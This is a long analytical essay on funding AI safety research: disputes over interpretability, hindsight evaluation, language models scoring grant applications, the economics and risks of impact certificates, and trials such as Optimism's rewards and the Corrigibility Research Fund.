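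Braun answered that he probably saw a larger gap in expected value between ambitious and incremental work than Shlegeris did. The ambitious work he considered a good bet included deep learning theory, research on the foundations of agency and some mechanistic interpretability. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Braun works on interpretability and Shlegeris's organization, Redwood, is better known for other approaches.

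They may not disagree much about the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has been "disappointed by the amount of progress" from ambitious work, including its own. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was milder overall in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He used to see a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a "high chance of medium big deal", though he also thinks it is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Someone can accept that the work fell short of its original hopes and still think it was worth doing. Shlegeris's harsher view depends largely on what the researchers would otherwise have done, which interpretability results can't show.

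Views of ARC's work differ too. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's returning head, argues that the safety community undervalues this kind of research. Shlegeris is glad that people tried it. ARC's work is at least as ambitious as most interpretability research, so his objection can't simply be to ambition.

In the same exchange, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. That is more than SFF's 2025 round, so a researcher with such a proposal had a real chance of getting money. The grantmaker did not think this settled whether funders discourage ambition. Another participant thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and that most of them had strong opinions and favourite research directions.

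It is hard to train more such people. One participant thought that attempts by MATS to teach research taste, meaning a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, had failed because nobody had a good enough way to tell whether anyone's taste had improved. Braun suggested an easier remedy, which is for funders to ask leading interpretability researchers about proposals more often, since those researchers could handle far more requests than they get.

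There is a similar dispute about forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that donors connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on it and should be able to see concrete gains by now. Much of that money was meant to improve decisions inside governments, where it is very hard to trace why anyone changed their mind.

### What time can settle

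People who look back on a project can disagree about what happened, what would have happened without the grant, and which risks matter. Take a correct theorem, and a retroactive funder who would pay $1 million for it if it was certainly needed and nobody else would have proved it. Carla thinks there is an 80% chance that someone else would have proved it just as soon, and a 10% chance that AI will develop in a way that makes it useful. Dev puts these chances at 20% and 50%. Their prices are

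Carla: 0.2 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

Dev: 0.8 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $400,000

Dev would pay twenty times as much as Carla, although they agree on every fact about the work.

The facts about a piece of research usually become clearer over time, as other researchers try to repeat an experiment, find a mistake in a proof or start using a tool. Hindsight therefore works fairly well for judging a benchmark or a piece of software, provided somebody keeps a record.

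Waiting helps much less in judging what would have happened without a grant, because nobody can observe it. There can be clues, such as a rival group publishing the same result a month later or another funder saying it had been about to pay. But people forget their old plans, so a funder should collect these clues when it makes the grant. The 80% chance used earlier for Timaeus reaching the same point without Manifund was an assumption, and nobody could measure it even after ten more years.

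Sempere ran into the same difficulty when he tried to work out the effect of the Oxford grant step by step. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder if so. He then guessed that the Oxford group's efforts would raise the chance of things going well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying these gives

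0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016

or a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. (Sempere's own answer is half as large, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%.) The advantage of writing out the steps is that other people can find mistakes like this. By 2030 everyone should know whether DeepMind has built such a system in Britain. The five-point improvement will remain a guess. Sempere based it mostly on one person with ties to the Oxford group having a senior strategy job at DeepMind, and thought a better estimate might be anywhere from less than half a point to more than five.

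Disagreements about which risks matter can last just as long. ARC's research is worth much more if simpler safety methods fail on future AI systems than if they keep working. Events may eventually show which is true, but possibly too late for a payment to encourage anyone. Until then, opinions follow fashion. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts recalls that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest topic in 2022, seemingly overnight. Having seen several such reversals, he is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research. Interpretability may be coming back into fashion too, since Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the field as "starting to feel exciting again". How much a retroactive funder pays could therefore depend a good deal on the year.

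### AI models as evaluators

If expert judges are scarce, AI models might do some of the judging. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They compared the models' rankings with those of human experts, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose scores they averaged over ten differently worded requests.

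| Who is compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| The model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two members of the funding panel | 0.38 |
| The model and one panel member | 0.14 |

The model agreed with a reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did, mainly because the reviewers agreed little with each other. It did much worse against the panel, but panel members probably agreed with each other partly because they had all read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own scores. The model was also given only two sections of each application. Thelwall and colleagues had to use models small enough to run on a secure computer without internet access, and today's leading models are far more capable.

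A better model may not judge unusual ideas any better. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar test on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The same Gemma model did best, with a correlation of 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between human reviewers. It did this with only the title and summary, and did worse with the full text. Perhaps it was recognising topics and methods that reviewers tend to like. That would help it predict reviewers' scores, but would count against a new theory on an unfamiliar topic.

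The Swedish applications also show why agreement with experts is a poor test of accuracy. A 1997 study of the same applications found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched the experts' scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias.

The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI more cautiously. According to Sandström and Thelwall, a model picks out the weakest-looking proposals and two experts take a quick look at each. La Caixa rejects one of these proposals without a full review only if both experts agree that it is weak. This has saved a small number of reviews. A safety fund with hundreds of applications could copy the system, though two experts reading quickly might both misread a strange but good idea.

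These studies test whether models agree with reviewers, not whether they can predict the results of research. Thelwall and colleagues mention one study of proposals to Fermilab, the American physics laboratory, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of project success well. Testing current models on old safety grants would be tricky because their training data may include the outcomes. A funder could instead record forecasts from a model and from its own staff for this year's applications, then compare both with what the projects have produced after a few years.

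## Impact certificates: how payment after the fact is meant to work

A retroactive funder can wait to see what a project produced, but the people doing the work need money before then. An organisation with reserves can pay for the work itself in the meantime. When refugees from Ukraine began arriving in Berlin in 2022, the non-profit ProjectTogether moved resources from its other projects to help them, and funders paid for the work afterwards. Protocol Labs, a software company that wants much more funding of this kind, cites this example. A graduate student with a new theory has no other projects to draw on, but could sell an investor part of any future reward. An impact certificate records who owns that reward.

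### One certificate from issue to sale

Suppose Maya needs $20,000 to spend six months on a theory of when an AI system will accept correction. A foundation has said it will pay for good work on this subject once other researchers have had time to check it. Everyone involved thinks there is a 10% chance the foundation will pay $500,000 for the theory and a 90% chance it will pay nothing.

Maya starts by issuing a certificate, which is a public record of what she plans to do. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023) has proposed a standard format, the hypercert, with six fields for who is doing the work, what it is, when they will do it, which of its effects the certificate includes, over what period, and what rights the owner gets. The record doesn't include how much good the work will do, because evaluators judge that separately and may disagree. Maya could issue separate certificates for different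 effects of the same work, but no two may claim the same effects, because she could then sell the same reward twice.

Omar, who once supervised Maya, pays $20,000 for 90% of the certificate, and Maya keeps the other 10%. Three years later the foundation looks at the theory. If it likes the theory, it buys the whole certificate for $500,000, of which Omar gets $450,000 and Maya $50,000. If it doesn't, Omar loses his $20,000, but Maya has still had six months' funding. If the foundation buys the certificate, it can also "retire" it, which prevents anyone from selling it again and proves that the foundation was the final buyer.

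In this example the foundation pays what it thinks a successful theory is worth, but a funder can also work back from the grant it would have made. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained in *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs* that retroactive funders would treat finished work like a grant proposal, adjusted for its chance of success. His example is an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, to which a fund would have given $20,000. On that basis, a successful conference should earn $40,000 and Maya's theory $200,000. However, the foundation would have to judge how likely the theory had looked beforehand, already knowing that it worked.

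### What the buyer owns

Anyone can use the theory, which the foundation doesn't own. The account of what the foundation does own has changed as the idea of certificates developed. Paul Christiano proposed certificates in 2014. In his model, the new holder "can claim credit for the project's impact", according to the wiki entry *Certificate of impact*. An altruist would value holding the certificate for a good deed as much as having done the deed.

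In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace set out to spend $10,000 on certificates for finished projects, in ten rounds of $1,000. *$10k of experimental EA funding* asked each seller to name the lowest sum for which they would undo the good their project had done. This wording spared sellers from working out how well the buyers would otherwise have spent the money. An auction designed to reward honest answers would then set the payments. One seller, Ben Kuhn, sold half the impact of a literature review on donation matching. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he told his readers to consider the review "only 50% as much of a good deed" as before.

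A donor who cares more about results than credit has little reason to buy a share of the credit for someone else's work. Denis Drescher's 2022 proposal, *Toward Impact Markets*, put more weight on investors and compared the system to a prize contest in which entrants can sell shares of their winnings. Drescher and two colleagues, working as Impact Markets, built a website for trading certificates. Their certificates eventually gave the holder only a right to a share of any retroactive funding.

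Hypercerts, which David Dalrymple introduced the same year, leave the choice to the issuer. The simplest hypercert gives its owner only the right to display their support publicly, so Omar would need to check that Maya's also included the reward. *What happened to impact markets* remained optimistic, though it acknowledges that enthusiasm has cooled since then.

### Why let investors choose?

Retroactive funding without investors does little for people who need money to start. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* concludes that at best it encourages a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway. Once investors can buy in, someone who knows Maya can fund her, and the foundation doesn't need to have heard of her until she has results.

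Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders* gives the example of a project that costs $1 million and takes a year. The donor thinks it has a 10% chance of success. Funding ten such projects would cost the donor $10 million for each success, so the donor should be willing to pay up to $10 million for one that has already succeeded. An investor who knows the team puts the chance at 20%, which makes the possible payment worth $2 million to the investor, twice the project's cost. If the investor could earn 30% elsewhere, both sides would gain at any price between $6.5 million and $10 million. The donor loses nothing if the investor has misjudged the team.

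The bargain works only because the donor and the investor disagree about a project's chance of success. If a charity has succeeded at the same task ten times out of ten, the donor might put its chance next time at 99% and the investor at 99.5%. On a $1 million project, the donor would pay about $10,000 extra to avoid the risk, but an investor who wants even a 10% return needs $100,000, so there is no deal. Certificates therefore suit unproven people with uncertain projects, whom a foundation finds hardest to judge.

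There could also be far more investors than the 30 to 60 people who now make AI safety grants, and they would have friends in places where no grantmaker does. It is less clear how much this would help, since Joel Becker found only two of his eight regrants through his large network and private knowledge.

Protocol Labs also argues that retroactive funding encourages honest evaluation. After an ordinary grant, neither the charity nor the foundation that backed it wants to hear that the money was wasted. A retroactive funder hasn't spent anything yet, so it has good reason to want a frank evaluation. Omar, however, would have $450,000 depending on a favourable one.

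### Sixty times better, or eleven thousand?

Drescher's proposal links to a rough estimate that impact markets would be 60 to 11,000 times as efficient as funding work in advance, with 500 as the middle figure. In a later debate, Impact Markets described its model as "over 100x as good" as the status quo.

Paying only for success cannot produce numbers like these. If ten projects cost $100,000 each and one succeeds, a foundation that funds all ten spends $1 million. A retroactive funder pays only for the successful project, but has to pay at least $1 million for it, because investors also funded the nine failures and will stop funding such projects if they don't get their money back. Retroactive funding moves the risk to investors but does not lower the cost per success.

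To lower the cost, investors have to choose projects better than the foundation does or get the work done more cheaply. If one in ten of the foundation's grants succeeds, even an investor who never made a mistake would be only ten times as efficient. To be 60 times as efficient, this investor would also have to run each project for a sixth of the price. Reaching 500 would require a fiftieth of the price, and reaching 11,000 would require less than a thousandth. The foundation would also save time on evaluation, but even if evaluating a project cost as much as funding it, eliminating evaluation would only double the efficiency. In the example from Impact Markets, the investor is twice as good as the donor at picking projects, and they have to share that gain.

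The estimate also counts gains that are harder to bound, such as money from people who would never have donated and founders who would otherwise have started ordinary companies. These gains might be real, but investors expect to get their money back with a profit, so their money is closer to a loan than a donation. The estimate multiplies several optimistic guesses and covers only the case in which the market succeeds. A member of the team worried that this method was much too likely to overestimate. A factor of two for some projects is much easier to defend.

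### What a delay costs

An investor should buy a whole certificate only if

p × R / (1 + r)ᵗ > C

where p is the chance of payment, R the payment, r the yearly return the investor could earn elsewhere, t the number of years until the payment arrives and C the cost. Maya's theory has a 10% chance of earning $500,000, so its expected payment is $50,000. For an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere, it is worth

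$50,000 / 1.3³ ≈ $22,800

if the foundation pays in three years. Omar's 90% share is then worth about $20,500, slightly more than he paid. If the foundation takes five years to make up its mind, the whole certificate is worth

$50,000 / 1.3⁵ ≈ $13,500

and nobody should pay $20,000 for it. The five-year project goes unfunded, though it costs the same, has the same chance of success and would earn the same reward.

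| Years until payment | Value today of a 10% chance of $500,000 | Payment needed to justify a $20,000 project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $22,800 | $439,000 |
| 5 | $13,500 | $743,000 |
| 10 | $3,600 | $2.8 million |
| 15 | $1,000 | $10.2 million |

A required return of 30% is high, and Impact Markets treats it as the top of its range. At 10%, the five-year project would be well worth funding, but a ten-year wait would still reduce the certificate's value to $19,300. A foundation making an ordinary grant may prefer quick results, but it isn't trying to get its $20,000 back, so it doesn't have to weigh funding Maya's theory against investing in the stock market.

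The less generous way of setting the price makes the investment less attractive to Omar. If the foundation paid $200,000 for the theory, his share would be $180,000. For a three-year wait to be worthwhile, he would have to believe that Maya's chance of success was above 24%, more than twice the foundation's estimate.

Impact Markets gives a more hopeful estimate, that an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere could wait eight or nine years to be paid. In its example, one in five of the investor's projects succeeds, compared with one in ten of the funder's, and choosing a project costs as much as paying for it. With grants of $100,000, the investor spends $1 million for each success. The funder would have spent $2 million and is willing to pay that much, so the investor makes a profit of $1 million. Impact Markets then calculates that $100,000 would take almost nine years to grow to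 $1 million at 30% a year. But the investor put in $1 million, not $100,000, and at 30% a year that sum doubles in about 2.6 years, so the certificate is the worse investment if payment takes longer than that.

In an idealised timeline for a scientific paper, Impact Markets supposes that it becomes clear within one to three years whether the paper has been finished, published and read. It also supposes that most of the paper's impact is clear only after ten years, and that experts stop revising their opinions after about fifteen. An investor who needs to sell in less than three years can therefore be paid for a paper's publication and warm reception, but not for its being right. Impact Markets sees an advantage in paying at that point, because investors may be well placed to help with promotion. But if only a handful of people can judge a theory, paying that early would reward whoever advertises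 it best.

Resale is supposed to help, because Omar could sell his share after two years to someone willing to wait. That buyer will also want a return, so resale works only if they are more patient than Omar or care about the research. Omar also has to find such a buyer. The Impact Markets team later set certificates aside, and *A fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and impact markets generally* predicts that each certificate would have had very little trading, since most projects need only $10,000 to $100,000 to start.

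With a chain of funders, the final payment could come even later. Impact Markets gives the example of start-ups that grow meat from cells. They would promise to spend part of their future wealth on the research that helped them, buying its certificates from the funders who paid for it first. If one project in five fails between the two purchases, the paper suggests paying 120% of the earlier price. That is slightly too little, because a funder with many certificates would sell only four fifths of them and get back 96% of its money. It would need 125% to break even, before any allowance for the wait.

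This assumes that the foundation will keep its word. Once Maya's theory is public, the foundation can use it for free, and by then the foundation may have new staff or new priorities. If Omar sees a one in five chance that it will have lost interest in three years, the $22,800 falls to $18,200 and he should keep his money. Protocol Labs suggests that funders commit in advance, by legal contract or through software that releases the money automatically. Its example is a commitment to spend $5 million on certificates every six months for ten years. This would make investors more willing to wait, but the funder would have to keep buying even in years when it found little worth having.

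### Sharing the gains but not the losses

A certificate's value cannot fall below zero. Its holders profit if the project does good, and they lose only what they paid whether it does harm or achieves nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that investors could therefore make money from projects that everyone expects to be harmful.

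Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $300,000 of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $300,000 = −$100,000

Nobody should want it to happen. But if a retroactive funder pays the full value of any good that results, the certificate's expected payment is

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $50,000

Even discounted at 30% for the year's wait, that is worth about $38,500, so an investor who cares only about money should pay for the project.

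Ordinary grants also go to harmful projects, and the unilateralist's curse means that one over-optimistic donor is enough to fund one. With certificates, such a project can get funded without anyone being over-optimistic. An investor can back a project they know is a bad idea, hoping that it happens to turn out well and that a retroactive funder, correctly judging the result, pays for it. In AI safety, an experiment might instead teach companies how to build more dangerous systems, or a campaign might set off a race between them.

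Impact Markets replied that long-running prize contests create the same incentive and do not seem to cause catastrophes routinely. This argument may have some merit, though Drescher had called in his own proposal for more historical research into the harm prizes have done. The team also proposed several safeguards.

The team ran its market on its own server, could delete any certificate, and was willing to read each one and admit people by invitation only. It wanted certificates for things with a clear author and an end date, such as papers, and thought founding an organisation was a poor fit. Drescher compared the market to a bazaar, where the organisers need only enough security to make thieves prefer to sell elsewhere. Ofer answered that sellers had nowhere else to go, because hardly anyone was offering large retroactive payments for work on the greatest risks from technology, and that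 a successful market would inspire less careful imitators. He added that the team had expected to end up with a blockchain version, which might be impossible to shut down.

Screening is the most convincing of these safeguards because a reviewer can reject a project that looks too risky. But it brings back some of the work that certificates were supposed to save, since someone has to consider in advance what could go wrong with every project. That is still easier than predicting which projects will succeed.

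*Toward Impact Markets* proposes that funders pay for the lower of a project's ex ante and ex post values. The harmful gamble had an ex ante value of minus $100,000, so it earns nothing even if it succeeds, and no investor who understands this will fund it.

Taken literally, the rule would also make Maya's project a losing investment. The ex ante value of her theory was 10% of $500,000, or $50,000. If the payment were capped at that amount, Omar's 90% share would give him a 10% chance of $45,000. That chance is worth $4,500 even before any allowance for delay, and he paid $20,000 for it. Every long shot has this problem, because it is worth far more after it succeeds than before.

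A funder could avoid this by using the ex ante value only as a test, paying nothing if it was negative and the full price otherwise. But then a mistake about the past becomes expensive. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect hindsight bias, meaning that people who have seen a gamble succeed will overestimate how good its chances were. If the funder looks back and thinks that the harmful project had an 80% chance of going well, its ex ante value seems to be

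0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000

and it passes. Under the pass-or-fail test, the funder pays $100,000 and the gamble is as profitable as before. Under the literal cap, the funder pays $20,000 and the investor's expected payment falls to $10,000, less than the project cost. So the version that protects better against gambles is the one that makes long shots unprofitable. Writing down forecasts when Maya issues the certificate would make the pass-or-fail version safer, because the funder could look up what people thought at the time.

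Neither version of the rule constrains funders who don't know about it. As Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out, a certificate's price depends on whoever will pay the most, and "you should buy impact that you like" is a much easier rule to remember. If nine funders refuse to reward lucky gambles but a tenth is happy to pay $100,000, investors can still sell to the tenth.

**Limiting resale.** The team was also ready to restrict how often a certificate could change hands. This would discourage people from buying into a bad project in the hope of selling to a more enthusiastic buyer before the results come in. It wouldn't remove the gamble, because an investor who has to sell directly to the retroactive funder still has an even chance of $100,000 and can't lose more than the purchase price. Omar would also lose his chance to sell early if a project is slow.

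Readers of the essay by Ofer and Cotton-Barratt proposed making somebody pay for the harm. Investors could put down a deposit that the funder destroys if the project turns out badly. In the example, the gamble has an expected profit of $30,000 before any allowance for delay, so the deposit would have to exceed $60,000 to make it unattractive. An independent researcher is unlikely to have that much to deposit, and no deposit would cover a catastrophe. An insurer could take on the liability instead and charge more for riskier projects, if everyone agreed on a panel to decide how much harm was done.

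Betting against bad certificates wouldn't work. A certificate with a 10% chance of paying $1 million is worth $100,000, however much damage the project does the other 90% of the time, so anyone who bets that the price is too high will lose money on average.

The designers of hypercerts accept the objection. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* advises against paying after the fact wherever significant harm is possible, because a system open to everyone has no way to impose penalties. Applying this advice in AI safety would take some judgement. For example, before Jesse Hoogland could have sold a certificate for his interpretability research, someone would have had to decide whether his team was right that the risk of speeding up AI development was quite low.

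## What trials of retroactive funding have shown

Omar paid for Maya's theory because he expected a foundation to reward it later. A retroactive funder can also pay for work that people would have done anyway. Paying them may be fair and may help them do more, but it doesn't replace a grant. The trials so far have rewarded plenty of finished work, but there is much less evidence that they led anyone to start a project.

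### The Impact Purchase

In the first round of their 2015 Impact Purchase, Christiano and Grace received eight submissions and bought parts of two. They paid $600 for half of Ben Kuhn's review of donation matching and $400 for 3% of the credit for a set of parties that Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Commons, had organised for readers finishing a long Harry Potter fan novel. The second round drew twelve submissions, according to *Impact purchase round 2*, and they spent the whole $1,000 on a one-seventieth share of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne.

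To compare the parties with the other submissions, the buyers estimated that 1,300 people had attended, that each extra guest led to about $15 of donations, and that Habryka deserved a quarter of the credit:

1,300 × $15 × ¼ = $4,875

All three numbers were rough guesses. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reports that it was hard to judge projects accurately while keeping evaluations quick enough to be worthwhile for such small purchases. The buyers didn't try to value mentoring because its effects seemed too hard to assess.

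The submission most like speculative safety research was a thesis chapter on moral enhancement and the complexity of human values. Christiano and Grace were too uncertain and sceptical about it to make a detailed estimate. Another buyer, using the name Larks, thought the chapter was quite valuable, and worked out how long the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would need to write something similar and what its researchers cost. But the parties looked like a better deal at the price, so Larks bought 9.9% of those instead, and the chapter's author received no money.

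A small amount was resold. Larks bought the organisers' 3% of the parties for $300, a quarter less than they had paid, and Owen Cotton-Barratt bought a third of Kuhn's review at its original price. Buyers disagreed about the Melbourne group's value, though. In the same round, Christiano and Grace paid a price that valued all of it at $119,000, while Cotton-Barratt's price valued it at $50,000.

By December the organisers of the impact purchase had spent only half of their $10,000. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) explains that the auction, which was meant to reward honest asking prices, had made the process much more burdensome for both buyers and sellers. Few new applications were arriving each month. For the last $5,000, the organisers asked sellers for one sentence and a price, and were willing to haggle.

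The Melbourne certificate covered work done in 2013, two years before anyone could have hoped to sell it. One submission did result from the trial, a blog post by Kuhn about selling half of his review. The organisers declined to evaluate the post because buying an advertisement for their own project seemed too self-serving.

### Certificates on Manifund

The next trials added investors. Manifund reports that a round of certificates it ran with Astral Codex Ten from March to October 2023 paid $31,000 to 18 forecasting projects, or about $1,700 each. A bigger market followed in 2024, with more than 50 proposals on subjects from AI alignment to chicken law. Scott Alexander had already given ordinary grants to some applicants to his ACX Grants programme, and those he had not funded could offer certificates. This made the market a good test of whether investors could identify promising projects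 that he had missed.

The announcement named five possible buyers: the following year's ACX Grants, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other funds connected with effective altruism. It put their combined giving at roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but that covered everything they funded, and they had only "expressed interest" in buying certificates. Manifund planned to send them the projects' descriptions and progress reports at the end of 2024 and let each decide what the results were worth. It urged the funders to say beforehand how they would value projects and how much they expected to spend, since investors would otherwise have little idea what to aim for.

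Investors couldn't keep their winnings. Someone who put in $100 and doubled it had $200 to give to charity. So the market could not test whether certificates will attract money from people who want a profit, which is one of the main hopes for them. This rule also removed the problem of delay, because money already set aside for charity isn't competing with the stock market in the same way.

Some of the investments were tiny. A member of Manifund's team put $50 into a video series that would cover AI risk and $50 into a plan to get people in India interested in alignment, both times to signal interest. Investments of that size can draw attention to a project, but they are too small to cover anyone's living expenses.

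The market also opened without an agreed way to price successful projects. One reader gave the example of a project that costs $1 and would be worth $10 to a funder. The funder gains $9 if it pays for the project with an ordinary grant, but nothing if an investor funds the project first and the funder later pays the full $10.

Alexander's rule of working back from an ordinary grant was supposed to prevent this, but sometimes the funder wouldn't have made a grant at all. The same reader imagined a project that costs $10 and that the funder gives a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. To the funder it is worth

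0.01 × $100 = $1

so the funder turns it down. An investor who knows better pays for it, and it works. If the funder now pays $100, it again gains nothing. If it pays $10, the investor gets the money back on successes, loses it on failures and would be foolish to do it again. A price somewhere in between could work for both, but the investor would need to know it in advance. So the rule gives no clear price for the long shots that certificates suit best.

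Someone who had discussed the design with Alexander worried less about the funders than about the investors, who seemed to be taking extra risk without extra reward. This person thought trying an imperfect market was better than continuing to debate it, but warned that if it failed, nobody would know whether to blame certificates in general or this version of them.

It is hard to find out how much the five funders eventually paid. At least one of them, Astral Codex Ten, had other pressing uses for its money. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications and said that some good ideas had missed out because there wasn't enough money. Paying for the previous round's successes would have left less for those applicants. An investor with a slow project also could not have counted on the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

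### AI Safety Impact Markets

Drescher's team tried to build a market specifically for AI safety. In *The Retroactive Funding Landscape*, Drescher (2023) hoped that investors would find good projects run by the many independent researchers and tiny groups that large foundations lack the resources to investigate.

The long-term plan resembled the trade in carbon credits. Evaluators would award "impact credits" to successful projects, investors would receive some of them, and governments or foundations would make standing offers to buy them. Drescher hoped that standard credits would spare projects from registering individually with the US securities regulator. In 2023 this was still a plan, and nobody could make a profit on the site.

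Drescher asked donors who might use the site roughly how much they gave each year, and published only the total. The figure was meant to show that money was available, but these donors had not promised to buy anything, so an investor would be unwise to treat the total as a pool of future payments. The site also depended on expert donors sharing what they had supported. That can help other donors choose, but it doesn't require certificates, and the team later set certificates aside. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about what investors would do if they had a real buyer.

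### Optimism and the problem of 600 projects

The largest trial, run by Optimism, is outside AI safety. Optimism runs a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and it rewards people whose past work has helped the network or Ethereum as a whole. In 2021 it paid $1 million to 58 projects. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, it gave 501 projects a total of 30 million of its OP digital tokens, worth roughly $100 million at the time.

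Drescher classes Optimism's programme as a simple reward because no investors buy in beforehand. Optimism has an obvious reason to pay, since better software brings more users to its network. A theory of when AI systems will accept correction has no such obvious buyer. Another advantage was that Optimism had set aside a fifth of its original tokens for these rewards, so developers could expect more rounds.

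In the third round, nearly 150 voters, known as badgeholders, had more than 600 projects to consider. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken a voter more than 100 hours. Voters could skip projects and use lists that other voters had published. These shortcuts made the task possible, but they favoured projects that voters already knew or that were on a list.

The voting rule added to this effect. A project had to appear on at least 17 ballots to receive anything, and its reward then depended on the median, or middle, amount on the ballots that included it. Suppose 17 people vote on a difficult piece of research, and the eight who understand it give it 1 million tokens each while the other nine give it 2,000. Its reward would be based on the median of 2,000 tokens, although the average is about 472,000.

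Setting awards by the median vote stops a few friends from winning a large sum for a project by voting for absurd amounts. It also prevents a well-informed minority from influencing the award, whereas SFF's S-process is designed to protect such minorities. If only those eight people had voted, the research would have received nothing, however highly they rated it. There may not be 17 people in the world who can judge a new theory of corrigibility.

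These rules gave teams a reason to spend time on getting noticed. A developer with twelve enthusiastic supporters gained more by finding five more supporters, even lukewarm ones, than by improving the software. It is hard to say how far popularity distorted the results, because useful software tends to become well known anyway.

Optimism then ran narrower rounds and changed what people voted on. Its fourth round, in 2024, offered 10 million OP to the builders of applications. Voters decided how much weight to give to various measures of use, such as the number of transactions an application handled and the fees it generated, and a formula used those weights to divide the money. Voters could therefore say what mattered to them without reviewing hundreds of projects, and an unknown team with many users could do as well as a famous one.

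The formula also shifted the incentive from impressing voters to raising the numbers it measured. Transactions are easy to create, and one person can open many accounts, so some of the measures counted only accounts that appeared to belong to real people. A safety funder could use a similar formula for software tools, perhaps based on how many research groups rely on them. For a theory, the nearest equivalents are citations and forum votes. These measure attention, and a theory that turns out to matter in ten years may have few of either today.

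Some developers probably built things because they expected Optimism to pay, since the rounds were regular and the sums were large enough to live on. But people who write popular blockchain software may also have salaries, investors or tokens of their own, so a list of payments can't show which of them would have done the work anyway.

### Grants and prizes for one neglected problem

The Corrigibility Research Fund began in 2026 with money from Peter McCluskey, a longtime supporter of alignment research. The fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in its first year, split about evenly between grants for new corrigibility projects and prizes for existing work. Its unpaid manager, MIRI researcher Max Harms, judged both the grants and the prizes.

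*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) gives several reasons for relying so much on prizes. The quality of finished work is easier to see, winners don't have to apply, and the hope of a prize may get many people thinking about a problem even if only a few are paid. The fund intended grants to start projects and prizes to support those that turned out well. It also invited researchers to team up with investors in the style of impact certificates.

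| | Grants | Prizes for existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Total by 30 September 2026 | $132,000 | $75,000 |
| Recipients | Eight projects | About two dozen researchers |
| Average | $16,500 per project | About $3,000 per researcher |
| How the fund found them | More than 100 applications | Harms's own reading and tips from others |
| Who carried the risk | The fund | The researchers |

The fund paid $27,000 of the prize money in July and announced the other $48,000 on 30 September. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) deliberately passed over some of the best-known thinkers on corrigibility, including Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in favour of people who were still working on it and had not yet "made it". A single judge can choose to correct for fame in this way, whereas many of Optimism's voters would each have had to do so separately.

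Judges can still reward only work they know about. Rubi Hudson won $14,000 for a paper on how to turn an AI system's goal into one that accepts updates. Harms considers the paper perhaps the clearest recent advance in the field, but had missed it when it came out in 2025. If a specialist can overlook work of this quality for months, a generalist funder will overlook much more, and researchers who promote their papers will have an advantage.

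Hudson's prize could have done little to get the work started, because the paper appeared before the fund existed. The fund had announced prizes for research done in 2026, but Harms ended up considering research from the past few years. The July prizes came so early that they almost certainly rewarded only work that was already done or well under way.

Nor were the sums large enough to live on. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to spend six months on a theory and has an even chance of winning as much as Hudson did. The expected prize is

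0.5 × $14,000 = $7,000

which covers about a third of the cost. Leaving Hudson out, the other winners received less than $3,000 each on average. A prize of that size might persuade someone to finish a half-written paper. Harms calls the awards more ad hoc than they should be, and hopes that future ones will be regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for.

Most of the grants described in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* went to people whom a prize could not yet have helped. Several were newcomers, including Ian Kahn, who received $35,000 to build a test of corrigible behaviour and train models to pass it. Jared Glover, who founded a robotics company and is moving into alignment, received $20,000 to study how language models represent corrigibility internally. Alfaxad Eyembe, an engineer in Tokyo, received $12,500 for games that demonstrate corrigibility.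 The smallest grant, $1,500, funded a palliative care doctor's pilot study of AI systems that override people for their own good.

Harms often paid for a career change as much as for a result. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* puts the value of turning a promising person towards alignment far above that of whatever project the first $25,000 pays for. A prize might eventually reward such a person, but only if they could already afford to change careers.

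The application process also improved some of the research before it began. Glover's first proposal looked to Harms like fairly generic work of the sort AI companies already do, and the two reworked it to address corrigibility more directly. Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate in Beijing, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist at Princeton, sent in a marginal proposal for a mathematical definition of corrigibility. They revised it after Harms told them to engage more with the concept, and received $20,000. A retroactive funder normally sees a project too late to give this kind of advice.

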